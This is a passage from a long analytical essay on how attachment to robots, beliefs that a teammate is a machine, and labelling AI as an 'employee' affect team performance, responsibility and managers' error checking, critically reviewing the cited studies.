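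Some of the difference may also come from the methods. Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* describes a study in which people empathized more with a physical robot than with a simulated one, so soldiers might protect a real robot more than the simulations suggest. But the personal risk in a simulation isn't real either, and someone who sends a character into danger to save a robot might hesitate to risk their own life. Nobody has measured which of these opposing biases is larger.

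In You and Robert's study, participants controlled every movement of their robots. An operator's enthusiasm can make a remote-controlled robot faster because the operator is driving, but it can't make an autonomous drone fly better. Attachment to a swarm therefore has fewer ways to help. You and Robert acknowledge that their results might not hold for autonomous robots.

A better test would give teams in the bottle race a shortcut that sometimes wrecks a robot. Researchers could vary uniforms and personification separately, and record how long each team took, how often it used the shortcut when the odds favoured doing so, and how much of the carrying its human members did.

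### The military debate

Writers on attachment in the armed forces disagree about how far to discourage it. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, argue that suppressing anthropomorphism entirely is neither possible nor desirable. Soldiers and autonomous machines will have to coordinate within seconds, often without time to exchange explicit messages. People understand behaviour fastest when they see goals and intentions in it, as when a pilot sees another aircraft turn and immediately grasps the purpose of the turn. A soldier who couldn't read a machine this way would be slower to cooperate with it and more likely to misunderstand it. Cappuccio and his colleagues recognize that anthropomorphism also has dangerous effects, and want training and design to take account of both the benefits and the dangers.

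The claim that treating machines as human-like is hard to avoid fits the evidence well. Carpenter's soldiers knew their robots were tools and bonded with them anyway. But neither set of experiments tests the main benefit that Cappuccio and colleagues describe. In the bottle race, each person steered their own robot and didn't need to guess its intentions. The simulations' reported results cover how people protected a robot, not how quickly they understood it.

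The benefit also comes from seeing the machine as having goals, not from the attachment that causes the trouble. To coordinate with drone 4, the operator needs to see that it is trying to reach the ridge, but doesn't need to care whether it gets home. In principle, a designer could make a machine's goals easy to read without encouraging attachment. This may be harder in practice, because a machine that seems to have goals may also seem to have something to lose. Cappuccio and colleagues say empirical work on such questions has only just begun.

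In *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, Johnson (2023) expects soldiers to anthropomorphize machines most when their survival depends on a close-knit team, when they feel isolated, and when they badly need to understand what a machine is doing. All three conditions are common in combat. Johnson warns that soldiers may rely too much on machines, and sees a moral danger that they may come to think their machine teammates deserve more protection and care than the people on the other side.

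Johnson anticipates the objection that soldiers in all-human units also care more about their comrades than about the enemy, and answers that this partiality is easier to defend because a comrade is a person. Hoijtink and Tröstl, in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, similarly contrast soldiers' empathy for robots with the dehumanization of the people who live where remote wars take place.

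The contrast is troubling, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. Soldiers dehumanized their enemies long before they had robots, and caring about a machine needn't reduce a person's concern for other people. Johnson also cites evidence that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target and suffer for it afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that technology makes soldiers indifferent. The bottle race had no enemy, and the University of South Australia's account of the simulations describes danger to the robot and the participants, so neither shows how people weigh a robot against an adversary.

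Johnson concedes that the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour is anecdotal and doesn't justify banning anthropomorphic design. The simulations are somewhat stronger evidence, because they compared a personified robot with a plain one and found that people behaved differently. They support Johnson's concern that soldiers will take risks for a machine. But they are weak grounds for a ban, because the result is preliminary and overall achievement in the simulated missions was similar with both robots.

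Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, go further than Johnson on how robots should look. They argue that a human appearance works against the main justification for sending robots to war, which is that fewer people will die. Soldiers may mistake robots for people at a distance and in a hurry. They may also become attached to robots that look like them, and then hesitate to sacrifice a robot to save a person, or risk their own lives to save a robot.

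Mamak and Kowalczewska first argue that a soldier who sees a human shape lying in the open may run out under fire to help it, even if the soldier has never met the robot and has no attachment to it. Neither set of experiments tests this, but the danger is easy to see, and a robot that plainly looks like a machine would reduce it. They recognize that such a design has a drawback, because stairs, doors and equipment suit human bodies, which gives engineers practical reasons to build robots with arms and legs.

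The simulations give some support to the second argument, since people did take on more risk to spare a personified robot. The argument is weaker in assuming that a different shape would prevent the bond. Participants in You and Robert's study became more attached to a LEGO gripper after putting it in baby clothes, and Johnny 5's team grew fond of it because it survived. Banning human-looking robots might weaken such bonds, but it wouldn't stop soldiers from naming a robot or remembering that it saved them.

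Hoijtink and Tröstl describe soldiers at a test site in Arizona watching a demining robot about five feet long, modelled on a stick insect. It lost a leg each time it blew up a mine, and kept going until it was dragging itself forward on its last one. It didn't look human, and losing legs was part of how it cleared mines. A soldier who called it back out of pity would have left the remaining mines in the ground.

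## What changes when people believe a teammate is a machine

The soldiers who grew fond of their robots knew that they were machines. That knowledge may affect how a team works, even if the machine's behavior stays the same. Suppose the operator searching the valley exchanges typed messages with a partner called Maverick. An operator who thinks Maverick is a colleague at another desk may explain the plan and expect Maverick to spot a gap in it, while one who thinks Maverick is software may just type orders.

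To measure the effect of believing a teammate is a machine, some researchers keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what they tell people about it. Simply comparing teams that have a human partner with teams that have an AI partner would not isolate that effect, because people and AIs also behave differently. Suppose teams find 20 targets with a person they know is a person, 14 with an AI they know is an AI, and 18 with a person they think is an AI. Belief then accounts for two targets of the six-target difference, and the partner's behaviour for the other four. The split might be different if the researchers instead told teams that the AI was a person, since people may forgive a clumsy machine more easily than a clumsy colleague.

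An automated script guarantees that the partner behaves the same way whatever the team believes about it. A hidden person playing the partner may become less helpful after receiving curt orders. The team's belief would still cause any difference in results, but partly through hurt feelings, which real software wouldn't have.

People also have to believe what the researchers tell them, which is probably easier to achieve now. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into online groups and asked 786 people afterwards which teammates were AIs. Participants labelled 32 per cent of the AIs and 28 per cent of the humans as AI, a difference small enough to be chance. They trusted the AIs slightly less than the humans, by a quarter of a point on average. But they trusted supportive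 AIs 0.7 points more than argumentative ones, so the AIs' manner affected trust more than whether the teammate was really human.

### Teams told that their pilot was synthetic

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested the effect of believing a teammate is a machine. Teams flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft in the same three roles as in the synthetic-pilot studies. In ten teams, the navigator and photographer were told that their pilot was a computer. In another ten, they were told that the pilot was a person at another site. Every pilot was actually an ordinary participant in a separate room. Each team flew five missions. They started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets and alarms.

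Mission scores averaged 259 when the pilot was described as a person and 256 when it was described as a computer (*p* = 0.94). The label also had no significant effect on how many messages the teams sent or on how well the experimenters thought they exchanged information. But navigators and photographers rated the pilot as a better team member when they had heard it was a computer, and were keener to work with it again. Cooke and colleagues think the automation impressed them. Software that could type ordinary sentences as a pilot would have been remarkable at the time.

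Cooke and colleagues also conclude that people feel a greater need to control a machine, because teams with a supposed computer teammate made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other teams. This is weak evidence, since the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45) and a few talkative teams could have produced it.

Two years later, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) described what appears to be the same experiment in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, but reached a different conclusion. They report that teams whose pilot was supposedly a computer planned less and performed worse, and that the lack of planning was associated with the poorer performance. In their view, merely believing that the pilot was synthetic made it harder for people to plan and to anticipate their teammates' needs.

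The 2016 report found no significant effect on planning or mission scores. The two accounts may rely on different measures, since the earlier one leaves out the scores for individual targets. Either way, a result that depends so much on the analysis is weak evidence that believing a teammate is a machine harms performance. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain, because nobody assigned teams to plan more or less. Teams that were already struggling may have had less time to plan.

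The researchers also didn't hold the pilot's behaviour constant, since each pilot was a different, newly trained person without a script. Random assignment makes the two groups of pilots equally good on average, but with ten in each, a few excellent pilots could create or hide a difference.

It isn't clear that people believed the label either. When asked at the end, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers who had been told the pilot was a computer said they had at some point suspected it was human. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading and may have prompted the answer. If most participants really had guessed, the experiment would have underestimated any effect of belief. The difference in how much they liked the pilot suggests that the label still had some influence.

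The project's next experiment varied the pilot itself. Ten teams had real pilot software, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter trained to request and pass on information at the right moment. Teams with the experimenter averaged 398 points and teams with the software averaged 293, while teams with a novice did about as well as those with the software. A pilot who communicated well therefore made a difference of about 100 points, compared with three points for the label in the earlier experiment.

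### Easy tasks and hard ones

Schelble and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, found a clearer effect of belief. Participants who thought their third teammate was artificial performed worse overall than those who thought it was human, but significantly better on the hardest task.

The researchers' summary doesn't explain the reversal. People may take more care over a hard task when they don't expect a machine to make up for their mistakes, or they may expect a machine to perform well under pressure and so concentrate on their own part. These explanations have opposite implications for design, because the first depends on low expectations of the machine and the second on high ones. The summary also doesn't describe who or what controlled the third teammate, or how closely its play matched between conditions, so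 belief alone may not have caused the differences.

Whether participants believed a teammate was a machine did not significantly affect how similar their mental models were, but it did affect how well they felt the team thought together. Part of that effect seemed to come through their own performance on the medium-difficulty tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that people judge a team partly by how well things have gone.

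The interviews in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* provide similar evidence. Participants worked in all-human teams, but those who thought they had an AI teammate found it hard to communicate with and felt that this kept the team from developing a shared understanding, according to a review of the field by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), *AI-teaming*. Schmutz and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' views of AI, because the teammates were actually people.

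That seems right, although those people may not have all behaved the same way. If any of them also thought they were writing to machines, they may have written more tersely, giving their teammates a real reason to complain. The interviews also record how people felt about their teamwork, not how well they performed. Together with Schelble and colleagues' result, the interviews suggest that people can feel they understand a supposed machine less well even when their measured understanding is no worse.

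Some studies find that people feel differently about AI and human teammates but perform equally well with both. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* describes two studies that compared an AI teammate with a human one. In the first, people in one role identified slightly less with a team that included an AI, and people in another role trusted a human teammate more, but the teams performed equally well. The second study, with larger teams and 318 participants, found no difference in trust or performance.

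### An AI peer among students

Believing that a teammate is a machine may also change how the people in a team treat one another. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, released in July 2026, 33 groups had 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI named Clever Lamarr, whose instructions gave it the persona of a fellow group member. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the instructions also discouraged a chatbot's usual offers of help.

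The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups, and its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers compared the wording of messages to measure how much each student responded to others' contributions and how much others took up theirs.

| Average for students | Groups with the AI | All-student groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to others | 0.065 | 0.098 |
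| Uptake of their contributions | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. Students with an AI teammate also felt more clearly that influence in the group was unequal. They contributed as much new information per message as other students, so they hadn't simply run out of ideas. The differences were there from the start and didn't grow over the session.

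None of this shows that the groups with an AI made worse decisions. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the study had no strong measure of decision quality or performance. In the later paper *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this study and an earlier one as evidence that an AI teammate can change the moral decisions a group reaches, but a different decision about the climber isn't necessarily a worse one.

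Another problem with the comparison is that students in the AI groups had one other student to talk to instead of two, and as Graffius notes, smaller groups have different dynamics anyway. Comparing the AI groups with pairs of students working without an AI would show how much this mattered.

The lack of a group with the same AI but no peer persona is a more serious gap for the question of whether to make AI seem human. The persona may have drawn the students' attention away from each other, but any AI that wrote so many messages might have done the same. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the true relationship could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to very strong, and the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. They also capped its messages at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which may help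 explain why each one added so little.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) gives a reason to think such changes could affect team performance. In that study, too, the AI talked more than its human teammates, who talked less than people in all-human teams. The researchers suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to lower performance. This is plausible when each person has information the others need, but doing badly could also make a team talk less.

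### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues used a less talkative AI and gave students more time to get used to it. Seventeen teams worked with an AI called Alex Ivy in weekly chats of about ten minutes, and the analysis included 48 students. Software limited the AI to about 30 per cent of the messages. For some teams it questioned hasty agreement, and for others it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions the team had overlooked.

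Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Students who used it still said words such as "teammate" more often in their spoken reflections than those who used the questioning version. Its friendly, inclusive style may have made it seem more like a teammate.

The students also rated how well their team combined ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the encouraging AI rated themselves lower than the others at first and higher by the end. The AI may have gradually helped people include each other. But the teams that found it least helpful improved most, so they may instead have bonded over finding it annoying. The study did not measure the quality of the teams' work, and it had no teams without an AI.

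Students' initial trust in AI did not predict how helpful they found Alex Ivy, but they rated it as more helpful in sessions where it said more. In the mountain-rescue study, students felt less valued when the AI said more. If both patterns hold generally, a team could rate a talkative AI as helpful even though it leaves the human members less chance to be heard.

An escape-room experiment by Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026), reported in *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, comes closer to testing human-likeness itself. Teams had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles. Some teams were three people, while others were two people and an AI, which was a plain computer box, an on-screen avatar or a lifelike humanoid robot called Abel. Conversations with the more human-like forms were closer to ordinary human conversation. But the researchers describe the link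 between the AI's form and team performance as only suggestive, and performance did not improve steadily from box to avatar to robot.

Some mixed teams did exceptionally well and others did much worse. All-human teams were more consistent and more likely to solve every puzzle, although they took longer and made more errors. Average team performance could therefore make an AI teammate look harmless when it helps some teams and hinders others.

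### Using AI without humanizing it

The strongest evidence that an AI can take over some of a teammate's work comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. Participants spent a working day developing products for their own business units, and independent evaluators judged their proposals.

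People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. The AI also seemed to provide some of the expertise that a colleague from another department would have brought. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with it, both produced more balanced proposals. Most of the benefit came from better initial ideas, and people's judgement was still useful for choosing among them.

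This experiment tested the effects of using AI. The paper calls the AI a "teammate" because it replaced some of the benefits of working with another person. The experiment did not compare an AI that had a name and personality with a plain one, or describe the same AI as a teammate to some people and a tool to others, so the results can't show that seeing the AI as a colleague improved anyone's work.

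People who used AI also reported more positive emotions, which the researchers attribute to its conversational interface. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test the same AI with a less conversational interface. People may have felt better because their work was going well.

These results are compatible with those from the mountain-rescue study. The Procter & Gamble study measured the quality of proposals and how individuals felt, while the mountain-rescue study measured how people responded to each other. A pair could produce a better proposal with an AI and still listen to each other less. In addition, the Procter & Gamble AI supplied knowledge that people lacked, while the mountain-rescue AI mostly added messages.

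An AI can also lower performance by changing how hard people work. Schmutz and colleagues describe a video-game experiment in which replacing one person with an AI led to more coordination failures and less effort from the remaining people, especially in teams with low or medium skill. A more human-like AI might restore some of that effort if people slacked because doing so no longer felt like letting someone down. If they slacked because they expected the AI to do the work, a persona that made it seem more capable could reduce their effort further.

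### Seeming human and passing for human

Even if people perform worse when they think a teammate is a machine, giving the machine a friendly name may not help. The belief experiments compare people who think their teammate is human with people who think it is a machine. An operator whose drone calls itself Maverick still knows it is a drone. To get whatever benefit comes from believing that a teammate is human, a designer would have to deceive the operator.

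Yan and colleagues' results suggest that such deception could work in a text chat. But the evidence that it would improve performance is mixed, and Schelble and colleagues' results suggest it could do harm on the hardest tasks. An operator who thinks Maverick is a person may also assume that it has understood an instruction that a human colleague would find obvious.

If the problem is that people plan less with a machine, there are more direct solutions. The search software could prompt the operator for a plan before the drones take off, and show which parts it has understood. Demir and colleagues recommend giving people more experience working with synthetic agents, which would also help them learn what the agents can do.

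Believing that a teammate is a machine can also help. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, 120 people exchanged ideas with a partner that always followed the same automated script. Those who thought it was a chatbot produced more ideas, and more varied ones, than those who thought it was a person. Because the partner followed the same script in both cases, this comparison isolates the effect of belief much better than the pilot experiment does. The researchers had expected this result because people may worry less about being judged by a machine, but the larger number of ideas doesn't by itself show that this was the reason.

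*IdeaBot* (Hwang and Won, 2021) reports three experiments on the same question, using creative tasks. In one, every participant worked with a person, but the researchers varied what they told participants about that person's identity. Juji (2021), the company that supplied the study's chatbot, reports that people consistently produced more and better ideas when they thought their teammate was a chatbot. Juji has an interest in that result, but the result agrees with the brainstorming experiment.

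Both findings concern generating ideas, where holding back can lose useful suggestions and a bad one does little harm. The same freedom could help in a search if it makes people more willing to admit a mistake. An operator who has forgotten whether anyone checked the gully may be embarrassed to ask a colleague a third time, but ask a machine at once. A persona that made the drones seem more like colleagues might bring back some of that embarrassment.

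The designer could avoid this without removing every human-like cue. In the brainstorming experiment, some participants also saw a name, picture and description of their partner, and the supposed chatbot's were meant to emphasize that it was a chatbot. A drone can likewise have a memorable name and a picture that clearly shows a drone.

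## What happens when an AI is called an employee

Some companies give an AI a name, a job title, a manager and a place on the organization chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, quote an executive at a logistics company whose AI has a job description and targets, "just like anyone else". In their survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31 per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organization listed AI agents on its charts.

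People still have to approve much of what these systems produce. In the drone search, the operator might have to approve a map of the ground already searched. The operator may check the same map less carefully if it comes from "Maverick, your newest team member" than if it comes from "the mapping software", because it seems to be someone else's work.

Wiles and colleagues tested this idea with office documents. On average, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on how well managers detected errors, whether they asked for further review or how much responsibility they accepted. Several press accounts omit this result and report only the large effects among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their organizational charts.

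### An experiment with planted errors

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the analysis includes the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told some managers that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

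The main measure of error detection, called F1, combines recall (*R*), the share of planted errors that a manager caught, with precision (*P*), the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A manager who caught 8 of 20 errors and raised 4 false alarms would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 with the AI tool label and 0.003 lower with the AI employee label. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the study could have missed a small average effect but probably not a large one. The human employee label made no difference to error detection either.

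### Firms that already list AI agents

The results were different for managers whose organizations already had AI agents on their org charts. The table shows the effect of labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool, with F1 multiplied by 100.

| Outcome | AI tool label, firms with AI on the chart | Effect of the AI employee label in those firms | Effect in other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (F1) | 44 | −6.9 | +1.5 |
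| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for further review | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

In the firms with AI on the chart, error detection fell by about 16 per cent and requests for further review rose by about 44 per cent. The differences between the two kinds of firm have *p*-values of about 0.03 and 0.004, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The evidence for differences in responsibility is weaker, with *p*-values of about 0.06 and 0.08.

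The study randomly assigned the label each manager saw, but not whether the manager's firm had AI on the chart. Comparing labels within firms that did is therefore a fair test of the label. It doesn't show that adding an AI to the chart makes managers more susceptible to the label, because those firms were also larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers were less senior and used AI more. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, firm size and working in technology did not produce the same pattern, but something they didn't measure, such as a habit of quick approvals, could still explain it.

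The subgroup is also small. If 23 per cent of the managers in the error-detection analysis worked for such firms, there were only about 55 for each label.

It isn't clear whether the researchers planned this subgroup analysis in advance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment three days before it began. The public entry lists the outcomes and the three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups: department, how often managers reviewed work, and how often they used AI. It doesn't mention organization charts, but the full analysis plan isn't public and may include them. Managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the labels couldn't have influenced their answers.

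Unplanned subgroup analyses are more likely to produce flukes. If researchers divide managers in four independent ways and the label has no effect under any division, at least one division will give a significant result about 19 per cent of the time. Wiles and colleagues report four divisions, although they present three of them as checks on the fourth. The result for further review would remain significant after a simple correction for four tests, but the result for error detection would not.

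They also have a reason to expect firms to differ. A manager who has never seen an AI with a formal role may treat "AI employee" as empty talk, while one whose firm has such roles may take it seriously. This is plausible, but researchers need to test it in another experiment with enough managers from firms that list AI agents.

### The 18 per cent figure

Many readers will have seen a different number, an 18 per cent drop in the errors managers identified when researchers presented the AI as an employee. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports this number without saying that it applies only to some managers. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also gives it as a general result.

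The figure almost certainly comes from the subgroup. In the same summary, responsibility fell by 9 points for the manager and rose by 8 for the AI, which matches the chart's results for firms with AI. Across all managers, the changes were only 1.5 and 3 points.

The 16 and 18 per cent figures probably differ because they use different measures. F1, which also takes false alarms into account, fell by 16 per cent. The share of planted errors caught fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37 per cent, a relative drop of about 19 per cent, and a slightly different analysis could give 18. Among all managers, that share fell by less than 1 per cent.

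In a later version of the paper, the effect still seems confined to the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 version, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The article reports that the label changed little for most managers but reduced error detection by about 16 per cent in firms with AI agents on their organisation charts.

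### Why managers might check less

Wiles's explanation starts with who seems to have done the work. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it. If they called the spreadsheet Steve, Wiles told HCAMag, they might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass gives a real example in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, which reports no overall effect. A manager told the researchers that people at the firm respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

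Shifting some responsibility to a human employee can be reasonable. Alex has a reason to check the budget before handing it over, because the firm can discipline or dismiss Alex for careless work. ALEX-3 faces no such consequences. One manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues said the firm wouldn't give the AI a poor performance review or withhold a bonus, and added, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". If a manager checks the budget less carefully because ALEX-3 seems responsible for it, nobody who faces consequences has a strong reason to check it.

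Suppose a check has probability *e* of catching an error that would cause *B* minutes of trouble, and the manager expects to bear a share *s* of that trouble. A manager who considers only their own time will make the check if it takes less than *esB* minutes. If *e* is 10 per cent, *B* is 100 minutes and the manager accepts 51 per cent of the responsibility, the limit is 5.1 minutes. If calling the AI an employee reduces that share to 42 per cent, the limit falls to 4.2 minutes, and the manager will skip a check that takes 4.5 minutes, even though it would save the firm 10 minutes of trouble on average.

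The manager in this example understands what an AI is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a formal model that similarly implies workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little, without any psychological bias, when their incentives differ from their employer's. Calling the AI an employee could make this worse by changing whom people expect to take the blame.

One result supports the idea that managers checked less because the work no longer seemed to be theirs. The AI employee label didn't make them more confident about signing off the documents, so the reason they checked less probably wasn't that they thought ALEX-3 did better work. Wiles told HCAMag that their attitude was "It's already not my job."

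Assigning some responsibility to the AI doesn't always make people check less. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, labeling the AI an employee raised the responsibility assigned to it by 5.5 points, a statistically significant change, and lowered the manager's by about the same amount. Yet error detection and requests for further review hardly changed.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Managers divided responsibility after the review, so some may have blamed ALEX-3 because they knew they had done a poor job.

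The researchers also changed more than the label. In the finance version, managers with the AI tool read that they had recently started using it and had used it to draft the budgets. Managers with ALEX-3 read that it had been on their team for six months, appeared on the organization chart and had drafted the budgets itself. A person might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system that has been in use for six months. The effect could come from the word "employee", the apparent experience or the change in who did the drafting.

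### Passing the checking to someone else

Some of the managers who requested further review were right to ask for help, though the rise in requests looks like buck-passing. Kropp describes it that way in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, and says it creates extra work for colleagues.

The researchers expected almost everyone to ask for further review if there was no penalty for asking, and almost everyone did. They had therefore planned a second version of the question, in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who thought they had probably missed most of the errors had good reason to ask. The average manager caught only about 41 per cent, so many of those who didn't ask should have done.

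In firms that list AI on the organizational chart, calling the AI an employee made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that suited their actual performance. These managers caught fewer errors, but they were better at asking for help when they needed it.

Further review might make up for the extra errors that managers miss when the AI is called an employee. Suppose a firm grants every request for review, and the second reviewer catches 37 per cent of the remaining errors. When the AI is called a tool, the first manager catches 37 per cent of errors and asks for review half the time, so together they catch 37 + 63 × 0.5 × 0.37, or about 49 per cent. When the AI is called an employee, the first manager catches 30 per cent and asks for review 72 per cent of the time, so together they catch 30 + 70 × 0.72 × 0.37, also about 49 per cent. The firm catches about the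 same share of errors but pays for 44 per cent more second reviews.

This calculation is optimistic, because two reviewers will often miss the same difficult errors. If the second reviewer also thinks of the document as ALEX-3's work and catches only 30 per cent of what remains, the total caught falls to 45 per cent. Checking was always useful in the experiment because every document contained errors. Less checking would do less harm if the drafts were usually right, according to the earlier reliance formula.

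### When people take more responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In four studies with 1,801 people, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't identify which partner was at fault. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

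In three of the studies, participants who imagined being the employee assigned themselves 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a person. In the first study, the averages were 48 with an AI and 41 with a person. Participants who judged another employee assigned that person 9 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. This is surprising because people often blame machines for errors and usually prefer not to blame themselves.

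Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having little autonomy. It follows instructions within limits set by others, so the person seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In one study, participants also rated each partner's autonomy, and those ratings statistically accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point difference in responsibility. But nobody varied the AI's autonomy, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between partners.

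People in another study judged how far an AI or human partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They saw less of a mind in the AI than in the human, but this didn't explain how they divided responsibility. If that is right, a label could shift responsibility to an AI by implying it has authority, whether or not people think it has a human-like mind.

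None of the four studies was preregistered. All four used imagined bank scenarios, and participants had no documents to check. People risk much less by accepting blame for an imagined error than for a real one at work.

### How both results can hold

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People could therefore take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague, but less when the AI is called an employee than when it is called a tool.

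The averages for all of Wiles and colleagues' managers follow this order. Managers took about 59 per cent of the responsibility with the AI tool, 58 per cent with ALEX-3 and 56 per cent with the human Alex. These differences could easily be due to chance. The managers could also assign responsibility to their team or leadership, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the slider ratings.

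The firms with AI on the chart don't fit this order. Managers there took about 51 per cent of the responsibility with the tool, 42 per cent with ALEX-3 and 57 per cent with the human Alex. They accepted less responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human employee's, which is the opposite of what Nyilasy and colleagues found.

Perceived authority could explain this difference. The bank scenarios described only "an AI system", with no title or role, whereas ALEX-3 had a place on the team and had apparently produced the drafts alone. A manager whose firm already gives AI agents their own tasks would have more reason to believe that ALEX-3 could make its own decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when people think an AI has broad delegated authority.

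The timing also differs. Participants in the bank studies assigned blame after an audit had found harm, while the managers were reviewing routine documents that nobody had complained about. A manager may skip checking a budget because it seems to be ALEX-3's job, and still feel responsible later when an error in it costs the firm money.

An experiment could test whether an AI's employee label or its authority has more effect on how responsible managers feel. Some managers would work with an unnamed tool that can release payments by itself, and others with an AI employee called ALEX-3 that needs approval for every payment. Managers should feel less responsible with the unnamed tool if authority matters more, and with ALEX-3 if the label does. The researchers would also need to count the errors managers caught, because people can feel responsible and still review poorly.

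### How designers choose between tool and teammate

People who build AI systems also worry about who will be responsible. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewers didn't suggest the terms "tool" and "teammate", but a similar distinction emerged from the answers.

Participants were usually comfortable using a language model as a tool that offered suggestions while a person decided. They became hesitant when it contributed to judgements as a teammate would. A user experience researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams responded by narrowing the model's task or adding reviews. Others abandoned a system even though they thought it might improve performance.

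Participants tended to think of a model as a teammate when it was doing more of the reasoning. That would make responsibility harder to assign whatever the model was called, so this doesn't show that the word "teammate" caused the uncertainty. Participants also valued a teammate-like model for brainstorming, as long as a person clearly made the final decision.

The designers became more cautious when responsibility was unclear, but managers in some firms caught fewer errors. This may be because the designers were deciding whether to use a system at all and expected to have to justify that decision, while the managers received finished drafts from an AI that their organization had supposedly already accepted.

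### What companies hope to gain

Leaders who call AI an employee often hope staff will accept it more readily. Kropp and colleagues report that the label didn't meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt AI. There was little room for an increase, since 89 per cent of managers already wanted to adopt the AI when it was labelled a tool.

The label raised the share of managers who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee from 58 to 69 per cent. But managers who saw it were no better at detecting errors on average, and in some firms they were worse. A company that only surveyed its staff might miss this and conclude that the label was working.

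Rogelberg also reports that the AI employee label made participants more worried about losing their jobs and less trusting of how their employer would use AI. But the March draft shows no effect on job worries, with about 21 per cent of managers concerned under either AI label. In the earlier survey, managers whose leaders described AI as an employee or teammate reported more worry and less trust. Rogelberg may be describing that correlation, which can't show that the description caused the worry.

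Advice to treat AI more like an employee can also refer to how a firm manages it. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, with people remaining responsible for oversight. A firm can do all of this for an AI it calls "invoice software", without giving it a human name or job title.

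## Do human terms describe these systems accurately?

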